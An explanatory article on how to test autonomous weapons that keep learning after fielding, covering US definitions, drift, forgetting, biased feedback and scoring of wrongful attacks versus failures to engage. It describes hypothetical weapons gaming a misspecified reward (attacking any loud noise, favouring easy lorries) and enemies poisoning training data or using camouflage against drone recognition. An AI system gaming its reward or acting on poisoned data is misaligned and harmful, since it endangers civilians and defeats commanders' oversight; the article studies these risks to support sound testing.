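# Testing autonomous weapons that keep learning after they are fielded

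## What a learning autonomous weapon is and how weapons are tested

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Some of these weapons may keep learning after they enter service, which creates a problem for testers. Suppose an army buys a reusable armed drone that hunts for tanks. Testers fly it for months over dry, open country, and it does well. It finds tanks, ignores lorries, and breaks off whenever it can see less than half of a vehicle. The army then issues it to a unit in wet, wooded hills, where most vehicles sit under trees. The drone's software adjusts itself after each flight. Six months later, the drone attacks when it detects only a glimpse of hull between branches, because it has learned mostly from partial views. The test report no longer describes how the drone behaves, even though the report was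 honest and no person altered the drone.

The case is invented, but the terms needed to discuss it are real. Most are American because the United States has published most of the available rules and test guidance.

### Autonomy and learning are separate properties

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets without being told to, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. To "select" a target means to identify an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that a person has picked out. These definitions follow the January 2023 text, which a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered to be updated.

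The line between them can be hard to draw. An operator can select a group of targets, such as one tank formation, but a whole type of target does not count as a group. So an operator who sends a drone to destroy any tank of a given model in a valley has launched an autonomous weapon, even though a human chose the model and the valley. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what a person selected. The term is even less precise outside the Pentagon, where different groups use competing definitions.

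The American definition of an autonomous weapon depends on who chooses the target, not on the weapon's materials, its shape or how advanced its software is. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande make this point in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Some quite old weapons therefore qualify, such as Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters on its own in the early 1990s. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) adds the US Navy's Phalanx gun, Israel's Iron Dome and the sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a set area. A commander can switch a sentry gun off, but while it is on, it selects the targets.

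None of these jobs requires a weapon that learns. A designer can write the rule for a simple sentry gun by hand, such as "fire if something moves inside this area." The Department of Defense's manual for testers, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), distinguishes between autonomy, artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning. Autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine. AI is one way to carry out the task. Machine learning is a branch of AI in which software picks up patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The guidebook's example is a driverless ground vehicle that might use machine learning to interpret its camera images and hand-written rules to plan its route. The vehicle could also be autonomous without using any machine learning.

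A weapon that uses machine learning may have stopped learning before it left the factory, a distinction that news reports tend to blur. Russia's V2U drone, which appeared in February 2025, can reportedly use AI to find, choose and attack targets without a radio link. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, but analysts have not settled how autonomous it is. The CSIS paper says that Russia has come closest to full autonomy on board a drone but that nobody has quite achieved it, then says a few pages later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Even if the V2U is fully autonomous, engineers could have trained its software in a laboratory and frozen it before launch, so a report that a drone "uses AI" doesn't establish whether it learns in service.

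Autonomy can also depend on a setting or an order. Anduril, an American arms maker, builds a drone called the Altius that can reportedly run a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack, so in practice the Altius serves as a semi-autonomous weapon. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. A weapon can learn whether or not it is allowed to act alone. A drone that needs permission for every shot could still be changing how it recognizes tanks, and the operator would see the result only as a change in the targets it proposes.

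### Four arrangements for learning

A machine-learning model is in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its output can be written as f(x, θ), where x is what the sensors pick up and θ is the full set of parameters. During training, engineers show the model examples, measure its errors, and let an algorithm adjust θ to reduce them. If training then stops, θ stays fixed, and the same x produces the same output next year as today (except in designs with deliberate randomness). Learning in service means that the algorithm keeps adjusting θ in the field, so θ on day 180 is no longer the one the testers examined.

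A weapon with fixed parameters can also surprise its users in a new region, because the region supplies an x that nobody tried in testing. If its users return it to the original test range, it should perform as it did before, but the drone from the wooded hills might not, because learning may have changed its parameters. Retesting on the original range can therefore help distinguish the two cases.

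Weapons can combine training and service in four ways.

| Arrangement | Where learning happens | Who releases a change | Do weapons of one model stay alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | In development only | No change to release | Yes |
| Batch retraining | Away from the weapon, on data from the field | People, as a software update | Yes, once every weapon has the update |
| Learning on the individual weapon | On board, during or between missions | Nobody | No, each follows its own experience |
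| Learning shared across a fleet | On many weapons, which pool what they learn | Nobody, unless the design holds the pooled version for approval | More or less, but they all change |

With a fixed model or batch retraining, the weapon's behaviour changes only when a human releases an update. Batch retraining can be quick, and the Department of Defense guidebook allows for weekly or even daily software updates, which leave testers little time to examine each one. But each new version can still be tested before the troops receive it.

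Learning on the individual weapon has no such gap. The guidebook gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and afterwards learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely perceptible, and it might be sensible in that wood but a serious handicap on a ploughed field or a dirt road. A tester would want to know that it had happened, whether it was a good response to the branches, and how it affects the vehicle's missions on other brown ground.

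Fleet learning is harder to classify because it depends on whether a person approves each update. Weapons might send their experience to a central computer, which merges it into one new model and sends the model back. If a person has to approve the merged model before any weapon loads it, this is batch retraining. If the computer distributes the model automatically, the weapons change without a human releasing the change. The learning could also happen outside the munition. The CSIS paper argues that the legal definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the command software that assigns targets to many drones at once. If such software learned in service, a single adjustment could change the behavior of every drone under it while the drones' own software stayed exactly as tested.

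The Pentagon calls learning in service "dynamic learning", and the guidebook treats it as a long-term goal that is not yet widespread. The guidebook also uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which elsewhere usually means AI that builds better AI, but here means only a system that modifies its own algorithm while deployed. An enemy can study a weapon that always reacts in the same way, while a weapon that adapts may keep up when the enemy changes tactics. The guidebook therefore lists two opposite risks for testers: letting an untrustworthy learning system into service, and holding back a useful one with excessive or outdated tests.

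### The usual order of tests

Military testing includes both verification, which checks that a system meets its written requirements, and validation, which checks that it does the job its users need done in the conditions where they will use it. For instance, a drone that recognises tanks at the specified distance can pass verification but fail validation if the specification assumed clear weather and its users also need it in bad weather.

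The manufacturer usually tests a weapon first. During design, manufacturer and government testers both carry out developmental testing to find faults and check the system against its requirements. If the weapon contains AI, they test the parts before the whole. The Department of Defense guidebook compares the AI to an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test separately and then again in the complete aircraft, because some faults appear only when the parts work together. For the AI component alone, testers mainly measure performance, such as how often it labels an image correctly, while for the whole weapon they assess effectiveness, meaning whether it accomplishes the mission.

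Operational testing puts the weapon in the hands of ordinary users in realistic conditions to judge whether it works in its mission. For autonomous weapons, those conditions include an opponent. Department of Defense policy calls for confidence that the weapon will function against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. If a weapon can run with or without human approval, testers have to try both modes and the handover between them, including the case where the weapon relies on a human to step in and no human does.

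The next step is deciding whether to field the weapon, which means making it available for operational use rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. A prototype that a unit takes into combat has been fielded, whatever the programme is called. In the United States, an autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and from three again before fielding. At the second review, the officials check, among other things, that the tests assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and that lawyers have completed a legal review, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of the treaty's parties. Some weapons are exempt from the senior approvals, chiefly systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive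 the review in cases of urgent military need. Weapons that skip the approvals must still be tested.

A weapon receives upgrades for as long as it is in use. Traditionally, engineers prepare a new version, testers run regression tests (repeats of earlier tests to check that the changes haven't broken anything), and the military service releases it. Directive 3000.09 requires tests of later changes too. The Pentagon is now moving towards the methods of commercial software firms, where automated regression tests run whenever programmers submit new code. This shortens the cycle a great deal, but people still make each change, and tests still run before it is released.

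### The item tested is the item used

All of these steps assume that the item in use is the same, in every respect that matters, as the item that was tested. The Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges that traditional acquisition treats a system as "static after deployment" and in no need of further testing.

The assumption lets testers try a handful of weapons and apply the result to hundreds of others of the same model, for years afterwards. Neither inference was ever perfectly safe, since seals perish, lenses fog and mechanics swap parts. But armed forces know roughly how hardware ages and inspect for it. A fogged lens also mostly makes a weapon worse at what it already did, whereas learning can make it better at something no tester has looked at.

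This assumption is easy to confuse with another, that the weapon will face the same conditions in use as in testing. The guidebook describes the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb that the Pentagon bought for fixed targets such as buildings. Aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. This use went beyond the original design, but the bomb itself had not changed, so testers could take one from the stockpile and test it against vehicles.

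A weapon with a fixed model keeps its tested configuration for its whole life. With batch retraining, each update changes the configuration, and the test results no longer match the weapon until someone tests the new version. If each weapon learns individually, testers can't infer from one drone's results how it will behave next year or how other drones behave now, because each drone changes over time and in its own way. If the fleet shares what it learns, the drones stay similar, so testers can still learn a good deal about the others by testing one, but only as they are that week. The guidebook calls test results for systems that learn in service a "snapshot".

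Department of Defense policy obliges commanders to use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with the weapons' testing and certification, which they can do only while the test report describes the weapon they have. If a commander in the wooded hills plans an attack expecting the drone to break off from a half-hidden vehicle, the plan relies on how the drone behaved six months ago, before further learning changed it.

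## How a weapon's behaviour changes after fielding

The drone in the wooded hills changed because its software kept adjusting its own parameters. Nobody has publicly shown a weapon in service that does this. Weapons in service change in other ways, and most of the public evidence of these changes comes from the war in Ukraine.

### What drones in Ukraine do now

Most AI models stay fixed in the field unless engineers retrain them, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force.

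NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a drone from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law that recognises vehicles with a neural network, which draws on hours of combat footage. A pilot picks the target, and the drone flies roughly the last 500 metres by itself, constantly correcting its course. Tracking a target only requires the software to update its estimate of where the target is, so the parameters that determine what counts as a vehicle can stay the same, even though the corrections can look like learning. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman similarly says that the drone compares its camera image with examples loaded beforehand.

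A drone that explodes on its target has no later flight in which to use what it learned. Data from its flight can reach other drones only through a radio link or a recording, and someone then has to build what was learned into new software.

Reports that seem to show drones learning in the field are also consistent with models that don't change during flight. Lrytas' *Daugėja ženklų, kad rusai ėmėsi itin pavojingų dronų kūrimo* (2025), a Lithuanian article relaying a report from the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, claims that Russia flew one new drone in attacks mainly to train its AI. The drone, apparently the V2U, carried an image-recognition computer and a drive of more than 100 gigabytes. Engineers could use such flights to gather footage and then retrain the model at home. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported that Ukrainian investigators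 found a computer of the same family in another drone's wreckage, with readable object-recognition software, which a fixed model would also need.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) is also easy to misread as evidence that Ukrainian drones were already learning in the field. It describes drones that learn from each operation through reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts itself by trial and reward. A few lines later, it describes the AI then on Ukrainian drones as limited to basic recognition and tracking.

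Ukraine does have fast batch retraining. In March 2026 it opened more than two million hours of combat footage to allied governments and companies, and the collection grows by over five terabytes a day, according to Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*. Footage is of little use for training until people have marked what it shows. Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian training platform, holds more than 5 million marked frames. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reported that Ukraine anonymises the data and releases them on a delay to protect troops who are still fighting. A model trained on them therefore starts out slightly behind current conditions at the front.

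Developers send their code to a secure platform and train their models there without taking the footage away, as a Ukrainian official explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s exclusive war data trains AI*. A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, offers visual and thermal recordings of aerial targets. More than 100 companies use it to train and check their models, according to Defence Ministry figures in *Development of interceptor drones*.

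Ukrainian firms mostly train small models that run on cheap chips and can be retrained quickly. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that they often start from free open-source software and retrain it for one sector of the front and one type of drone. Developers can release new versions soon after a new threat appears. The team behind Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for aircraft, needs about a week to record enough of a new drone's sound, and then updates every station remotely. Zvook is a sensor, not a weapon, but some Ukrainian drone makers reportedly offer subscriptions with continuing software updates, according to *Ukraine offers AI battlefield training data to drone partners*. Russian firms with both civilian and military customers also retrain continuously, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

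The Avengers team tests new models on a validation set of images that it keeps out of the training data. For a given Russian tank, the set includes images of it in other paint colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. A good score shows that the model recognises difficult stored pictures, but it is weak evidence of how a drone carrying that model flies, tracks and strikes.

### A fixed model in changed surroundings

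Between updates, the weapon's parameters stay the same while conditions in the war change. The result is drift, a gradual change in the operating conditions, the incoming data or the weapon's behaviour that makes earlier test results less reliable. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) distinguishes data drift from a wider category, model drift. In data drift, the weapon encounters scenes unlike those in its training data, perhaps because a long war has altered the landscape. Model drift also includes cases where the correct label for the same image changes. For example, if an army adopts new uniforms, "enemy soldier" may no longer be the correct label for an image that once showed one.

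Here x is the sensor input, as in the previous section, and y is the correct label. Data drift changes p(x), the frequency of different inputs, while in the uniform example, p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, changes. A test on images from before the change detects neither, because those images keep their old labels and the model still classifies them correctly.

In 2022, the Avengers team's models lost much of their use after Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine and vehicles stopped moving freely along main roads. The team had trained the models on footage from fixed cameras beside those roads, where Russian columns had been passing. It switched to drone footage, in which vehicles appeared at different angles, sizes and resolutions.

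Experience in Ukraine also shows roughly how much conditions matter. According to CSIS, target recognition on drones works at up to 2 kilometres in optimal conditions but averages about 1 kilometre in combat. These figures come from interviews, not a controlled trial, but a tester who measured range only in optimal conditions could overstate it by a factor of two. A drone can also perform worse because conditions change while its hardware stays the same. The American firm Skydio built its X2 drone with fixed radio frequencies, to US military requirements from the early 2010s, and it struggled against Russian jamming in 2022.

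### New data and lost skills

When new data do alter the parameters, the change can spread well beyond the cases that prompted it. A toy version of the drone from the hills shows how. Suppose its software gives each scene a score:

score = a·H + b·G

H is the share of a tank's hull visible to the camera, and G is the share of the scene covered by leaves. The drone attacks if the score is 0.5 or more. It comes from the factory with a = 1 and b = 0, so it attacks when at least half the hull is visible, regardless of G.

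In the hills, the drone detects a shape that is 30% visible hull and 70% leaves, which its software scores at only 0.3. A second drone confirms that the shape was a tank, and the software trains on that example until the score reaches 1. The standard training method, gradient descent, changes each parameter in proportion to its input, so the hull parameter a ends at 1.36 and the leaf parameter b at 0.84.

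| Scene | H | G | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in the open | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| Tank mostly behind a wall | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| The confirmed tank under trees | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bush with no tank | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.84 |

A drone that keeps learning after it is fielded might start attacking bushes with nothing in them and tanks behind walls, both of which it used to leave alone. If the original test range had only bare ground and tanks in the open, repeating the original test would reveal neither change, because a retest can catch only changes that show up in the scenes it includes.

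The drone's changed response to the bush is a small example of catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new overwrites something old because both depend on the same parameters. The update included no example of an empty bush, so nothing preserved the old behaviour. Engineers could put one back into the training data. The parameters would then settle at a = 3.33 and b = 0, and the drone would ignore bushes again, but it would attack any tank with just 15% of its hull showing.

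Since the late 1980s, computer scientists have documented non-military neural networks forgetting earlier training in the laboratory. The Department of Defense guidebook lists forgetting as a risk for weapons that learn in service, and warns that this learning could eventually replace nearly all of the initial training. It reports no measured case, so any estimate of the effect's size in a real weapon is a guess. In a crude model where each flight replaces 1% of the influence of earlier experience on the parameters, the initial training's share of the total influence after n flights is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% after 100 flights and 5% after 300.

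Real networks forget less evenly, because the skills a drone uses every day get constant practice while rarely used ones fade. The guidebook singles out situations that are rare but highly important, and an ambulance on a military road might be one. Testers could detect that the drone's skill in handling this situation had faded by repeating an old test, but only if that test included an ambulance.

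### What the weapon finds out about its own attacks

A weapon that learns needs a signal its software can measure that marks some outcomes as better than others. Colijn and Podar imagine a system that is ordered to reduce the enemy's presence and measures its success by how little gunfire it detects. It starts attacking any source of loud noise, including building sites and fireworks. A real weapon would presumably have a fixed list of target types, but the example shows why a test can miss a bad signal. On a range, the only loud noise may come from the simulated enemy's guns, so a drop in noise would correctly indicate a smaller enemy presence.

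A more sensible signal, such as confirmed hits per flight, could have a milder version of the same fault. If supply lorries are easier to hit than air-defence vehicles, the drone improves its score by attacking lorries instead of the more important air-defence vehicles.

Even a well-chosen feedback signal comes mostly from the targets a weapon attacks. Somebody may later find out what a drone hit, but if it declines to attack a vehicle, the vehicle drives away and usually nobody learns what it was. Banks have the same problem with loans, since a lender sees whether its borrowers repay but never whether the applicants it rejected would have.

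Suppose a drone passes 1,000 vehicles in a month, of which 200 are tanks. It attacks 150 tanks and 10 other vehicles, so 94% of its attacks are correct. The software learns from the 10 mistakes and becomes more cautious. The next month, with the same traffic, the drone attacks 100 tanks and 2 other vehicles. The share of correct attacks rises to 98%, but the drone now misses half the tanks instead of a quarter, and this increase does not appear in the log.

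A mistaken attack can lead to a correction if somebody identifies the wreck, but a mistaken refusal to attack tends to last because it usually produces no evidence of the error. Similarly, the guidebook's vehicle that learned to avoid brown surfaces will never drive onto the ploughed field that would have shown it was wrong. A civilian system, such as a film recommender, can get round this problem by occasionally trying an option it rates poorly, but a weapon can't fire at a vehicle it has classed as civilian to find out who was inside.

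Feedback from attacks is often uncertain too. The Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. If the log contained only "armoured vehicle", "locked" and "detonated", the attack would look like a success. A one-way drone also destroys its camera when it detonates, so another drone or people on the ground have to confirm the result.

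Footage of an attack does not always show whether the weapon hit its intended target. After seven Russian drones attacked the Ukrainian village of Velykyi Burluk, hitting civilian vehicles and people at a market, Lrytas reported that it was unclear whether the AI had misidentified its targets or the Russians had meant to attack civilians. If engineers use such footage in the next round of training, someone has to decide whether to label it a success or an error.

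### An enemy who supplies the data

An enemy can make a weapon behave differently without touching it. In May 2026, pictures appeared of Russian military lorries painted in zebra stripes copied from First World War ship camouflage, apparently to confuse the image recognition on Ukrainian drones. According to Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026), the stripes are meant to keep the software's confidence below the level required for an attack. Thermal sensors detect the engine's heat, so the paint does not affect them, and a human observer can easily spot the stripes. A tester would therefore expect drones with ordinary cameras to fail to engage more often, and drones with thermal cameras to behave much as before.

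Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI specialist at the University of Texas, says in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that engineers will probably retrain the model on thousands of images of striped vehicles, then the Russians will change the pattern and the cycle will start again. A lorry with swirls instead of stripes has already appeared. Brave1, the Ukrainian innovation agency, declined to discuss specifics, so judgements of how well the paint works still rest on expert opinion.

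Retraining the model to recognise military lorries whatever their paint could also make it worse at telling them from civilian ones. This matters because Ukrainian drones look for targets on roads that civilians use. Geert De Cubber, of Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that obvious cues for the software would include forest-green paint and the letter Z, a symbol of the invasion. A retrained model would rely less on those cues, and may confuse army lorries with farmers' lorries more often. A test with only repainted army lorries would show an improvement but miss this confusion, so testers would have to include civilian lorries again.

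An enemy can also try to corrupt what a weapon learns from field data, which is called data poisoning. Poisoned examples teach the model a wrong lesson that it applies later, rather than fooling it only once. The National Academies committee expected models to improve as they absorb more operational data, but warned that corrupted or poisoned data could cut performance significantly, especially if nobody detects the attack. The enemy already controls much of what a drone's camera sees, so it can poison the data without breaking into a computer. In batch retraining, people handle the footage before it is used to train a new version, so they have a chance to notice the poisoning. They don't have that chance when the weapon learns on board. Testers can check before fielding how easily a model picks up bad lessons, but they can't examine data the enemy hasn't yet supplied.

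### Weapons and operators that grow apart

Suppose the toy drone left the factory with an identical one that stayed in open country and learned nothing new. If both are shown the same empty bush, the drone from the hills scores it at 0.84 and attacks, while the other scores it at 0 and flies on. The same test report covers both. Drones in a single unit can also diverge, because each encounters different vehicles. Even the same examples can produce different parameters if the drones learn from them in a different order.

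Batch retraining also makes drones differ from one another, but the differences are easier to trace. When Ukrainian engineers fit a model to one sector and one drone, they gain accuracy there, but two drones that look alike may then carry different models, and a brigade that moves along the front may take the wrong model with it. Each version comes from a known release, so a technician can look up which one a drone carries and what tests it passed, whereas a drone that has learned on its own has no such release.

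Operators also change after a weapon is fielded. AI guidance has raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, according to CSIS, and new operators can learn the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. People with that experience have good reason to trust the machine and less practice at working without it. In NPR's account of a test flight, the pilot lets go of the control stick once the drone has locked on.

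Most of the evidence that people check a machine less closely as it proves reliable comes from civilian settings, chiefly airline cockpits and cars with driver assistance. The effect on a weapon's results could still be large. Suppose 5 of every 100 targets a drone proposes are wrong, and an attentive operator catches 4 of them, leaving 1 wrongful attack. An update then cuts the wrong proposals to 2 in 100, but the operator has come to trust the drone and now catches only a quarter of them. Wrongful attacks rise to 1.5 per 100 proposals, even though the drone has improved. A test of the drone alone would miss this, and so might a test with newly trained operators who know they are being watched.

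The pressure on operators to check targets less carefully may grow. The Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses, reportedly lets an operator choose an object, which the AI may have flagged, and leave the rest to the drone, so one person could oversee several drones at once. Brave1 insists that a human authorises every strike. If a weapon also learned from those authorisations, each careless approval would enter its training data as a correct answer.

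## Scoring wrongful attacks and failures to engage

A weapon that changes in service can become too ready to attack or too reluctant, so testers have to count two kinds of error. A wrongful attack is a use of force against a person or object that commanders did not intend to attack. A failure to engage happens when the weapon does not attack a target it should have attacked. If a test counted only wrongful attacks, a useless drone that never fired would get a perfect score.

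The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 rules out scoring that favours a system for never engaging. Its glossary says that minimising failure means reducing wrongful attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and that it "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets." The glossary still treats the two errors unequally. Wrongful attacks have their own entry, which also covers unacceptable collateral damage, while failures to engage are covered only by the reference to mission objectives. The directive sets no numerical limit for either. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive, but no new version appears to be public.

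Sometimes a weapon should not attack. Under the directive, it must break off or ask its operator if it can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. The drone from the wooded hills originally broke off whenever it could see less than half of a vehicle, so it correctly left a mostly hidden tank alone. If testers count that tank as a missed target, the original drone looks over-cautious, and the version that has learned to attack when it sees only a small part of a hull looks like an improvement. To avoid this, testers have to write down before the test which targets the weapon should attack.

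### Choosing a threshold

The threshold is the score an object needs before the weapon attacks it. A lower threshold catches more real targets but also more false ones. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass a drone and 10 of them are lawful targets. With a low threshold, the drone detects 95% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other vehicles. With a high threshold, it detects 70% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other vehicles.

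| Setting | Right attacks | Wrongful attacks | Missed targets | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 98.96% | 49% | 95% |
| Strict | 7 | 1 | 3 | 99.60% | 88% | 70% |
| Never fires | 0 | 0 | 10 | 99.00% | undefined | 0% |

Accuracy is the share of all vehicles that the drone handles correctly. Precision is the share of its attacks that are correct, and recall is the share of targets that it attacks. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires test strategies to include metrics such as these. Accuracy alone would be misleading here, because a drone that never fires scores slightly higher on it than one on the loose setting.

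About half of the attacks at the loose setting are wrongful, even though the false-alarm rate is only 1%, because 1% of the 990 other vehicles is about as many as 95% of the 10 targets. Testers can easily miss this if targets are much more common on the test range. If they drive 500 targets and 500 other vehicles past the same drone, it makes 475 correct attacks and 5 wrongful ones, a precision of 99%.

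*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example of a machine that checks routes for mines. The study comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which advises the US government. In a test on 100 mined and 100 clear routes, the machine correctly identifies 99 of the mined routes and 95 of the clear ones, so it is 97% accurate. If only one route in ten is mined, 69% of its mine warnings are correct. If one in a hundred is mined, only 17% are. Testers can use different proportions from those in the field, but they must then recalculate the results for the real proportions, or for several possible ones if nobody knows the true figure.

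The best threshold also depends on how bad each error is. In the example with 10 targets, moving from the loose to the strict setting prevents about 9 wrongful attacks and lets 2.5 more targets escape. The strict setting is better unless a missed target is more than three and a half times as bad as a wrongful attack. But if 200 of the 1,000 vehicles are targets, the same change prevents about 7 wrongful attacks and lets 50 more targets escape. The strict setting is then better only if a wrongful attack is more than about seven times as bad as a missed target.

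Commanders have to make that comparison, within the limits of the law of war, and their answer will vary with the mission. If the weapon fails to stop an incoming missile, the ship it is defending can sink, while a missed lorry may matter little. Among wrongful attacks, hitting an ambulance is much worse than hitting an abandoned tractor, so a useful test report lists what the weapon hit as well as how often it was wrong.

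### How learning moves the threshold

Suppose the drone's software estimates the probability p that a vehicle is a lawful target. Its training gives r points for each right attack, deducts w points for each wrongful one, and gives nothing for holding fire. The expected score for attacking is

p·r − (1 − p)·w

which is positive only if p is greater than w/(w + r). If a wrongful attack costs 9 points and a right one earns 1, the software learns to attack when it is more than 90% sure.

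If training penalises wrongful attacks and gives no credit for hits, r is 0 and the threshold rises to 1, so firing can never raise the drone's score. If training rewards only hits, w is 0 and the threshold falls to 0, so any vehicle that might be a target is worth attacking. A one-way drone could still score higher by waiting, since attacking now gives up the chance of a better target later.

Less extreme versions can arise by accident. If investigators discover only half of the wrongful attacks, the average penalty falls from 9 points to 4.5, and the threshold drops from 90% to about 82%. A penalty for missed targets would counter a drift towards refusal, but as the previous section explained, a weapon seldom receives data on whether something it didn't attack was a target.

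In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, another IDA study, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) note that developers often deliberately bias a system that has to recognise rare events, by training it on roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples and then penalising false positives more heavily. If a weapon trained this way went on learning in service with equal penalties, the bias could wear off. The Pentagon's 2024 manual offers little help here because it does not yet cover reinforcement learning.

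Wrongful attacks can fall because the drone has become better at recognising targets, or only because its threshold has risen. Sparrow and colleagues illustrate the difference with a radar that detects moving objects. Fast vehicles stand out clearly from the background, so if the radar misses them, something is broken and engineers can probably fix it. With slow vehicles, wind can cause false alarms even in a radar that works properly. Raising the threshold removes some of those alarms but also makes the radar miss some real vehicles. The radar can't distinguish some stationary targets from their surroundings at any setting.

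Testers can apply the same reasoning to a drone that has moved from the loose results to the strict ones after six months of learning. They lower its threshold until it again detects 95% of targets. If false alarms return to 1%, learning has only made the drone less likely to attack. If they rise only to 0.3%, the drone has become better at telling targets from other vehicles. Testers can do this without flying the drone again if it recorded its score for every vehicle, including those it did not attack.

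### Judging the decision as well as the result

A drone might mistake a bush for a tank, attack it, and destroy a real tank hidden behind it. It might also identify a tank correctly and begin its dive just before a civilian car pulls alongside. Testers who looked only at results would count the first attack as a success and the second as a wrongful attack, even though only the second decision was sound. Porter and colleagues want testers to judge decisions separately from their results, because every method of deciding sometimes fails. A failure may be an unusual case for a good method or the predictable result of a bad one. The distinction matters even more if the weapon learns from results, since the first attack would teach it to attack more bushes.

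One approach divides a system's decisions into setting a goal, working out the situation and choosing the next action. To score how well a drone works out the situation, testers compare what it recorded with what was there. If the drone reports a tank in some trees at 13:09, testers can score the report only if they know where every tank on the range was at that minute. Actions are easier to score, because testers can check whether the drone achieved the goal it was pursuing.

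Goals are the hardest to score because a mission can fail for unrelated reasons long after the weapon made a good choice. Porter and colleagues recommend measuring progress during the mission, just as people judge a single play in American football partly by the yards gained. For an attack, testers could score detection, identification, tracking and the strike separately. Experts can also judge the weapon's reasoning, as military instructors do when they ask a student to explain a questionable decision, but only if the software produces an explanation or record they can follow.

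Such records also show what needs repair. Sparrow and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Early reports suggested that the car had detected the pedestrian but had not tried to avoid a collision. It might have misclassified the person as a plastic bag, misjudged where they were on the road, or predicted that they would be out of the way in time. Or it might have detected the danger and left the response to the human driver, because its designers wanted to avoid constant braking for harmless objects. The investigation was unfinished, so these were only possibilities, but each would need a different repair. Similarly, when a drone lets a tank pass, more training images might help if it misclassified the tank as a lorry, but not if it identified the tank correctly and wrongly predicted that it would leave the permitted area.

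Manufacturers can optimise for any published score at the expense of the mission. Porter and colleagues suggest using several measures for each part of the task, hiding the exact criteria from developers, varying the test sites and adding an overall judgement of the mission. Hiding the criteria doesn't help if the weapon's software is learning to maximise a similar score. If a drone learns from confirmed hits, for example, testers need another measure of success.

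### When the weapon hands a decision back

A weapon can also leave doubtful cases to its operator. Suppose the drone attacks by itself above the strict threshold, ignores everything below the loose one, and refers whatever falls in between to the operator. In the example with 10 targets, it refers about 11 of the 1,000 vehicles, of which 2.5 on average are targets and 9 are not. An operator who judged all of them correctly would bring the total to 9.5 right attacks and 1 wrongful one. An operator who approved them all would produce the results of the loose setting, and one who always answered too late would produce those of the strict setting. The drone behaves identically in all three cases, so a test has to include the operator.

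Sparrow and colleagues describe three ways such handovers fail. The operator may not know what the machine is doing, may notice a problem too late, or may be too slow or out of practice to step in. Their example is Tesla's driver-assistance system. Its radar raised many false alarms for stationary objects, so the designers had it ignore them and relied on the driver to watch for real obstacles. In two incidents, distracted drivers ran into stationary fire engines at high speed.

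To detect these problems in a trial, testers measure how much operators trust the machine and rely on it, how well they understand the situation, how heavy their workload is, and how often they fail to correct its errors. They also check whether the machine's requests are clear and come at a useful moment. Too much explanation can make performance worse. Sparrow and colleagues report a 2012 experiment by Chen and Barnes in which people guided a convoy of robots with help from a software planner. People and software together did best when the planner gave a reason for each suggested change of route, such as dense fog. They did worse when it gave no reason. They also did worse when it added the age of its information, because this led to overload and too much reliance on the planner.

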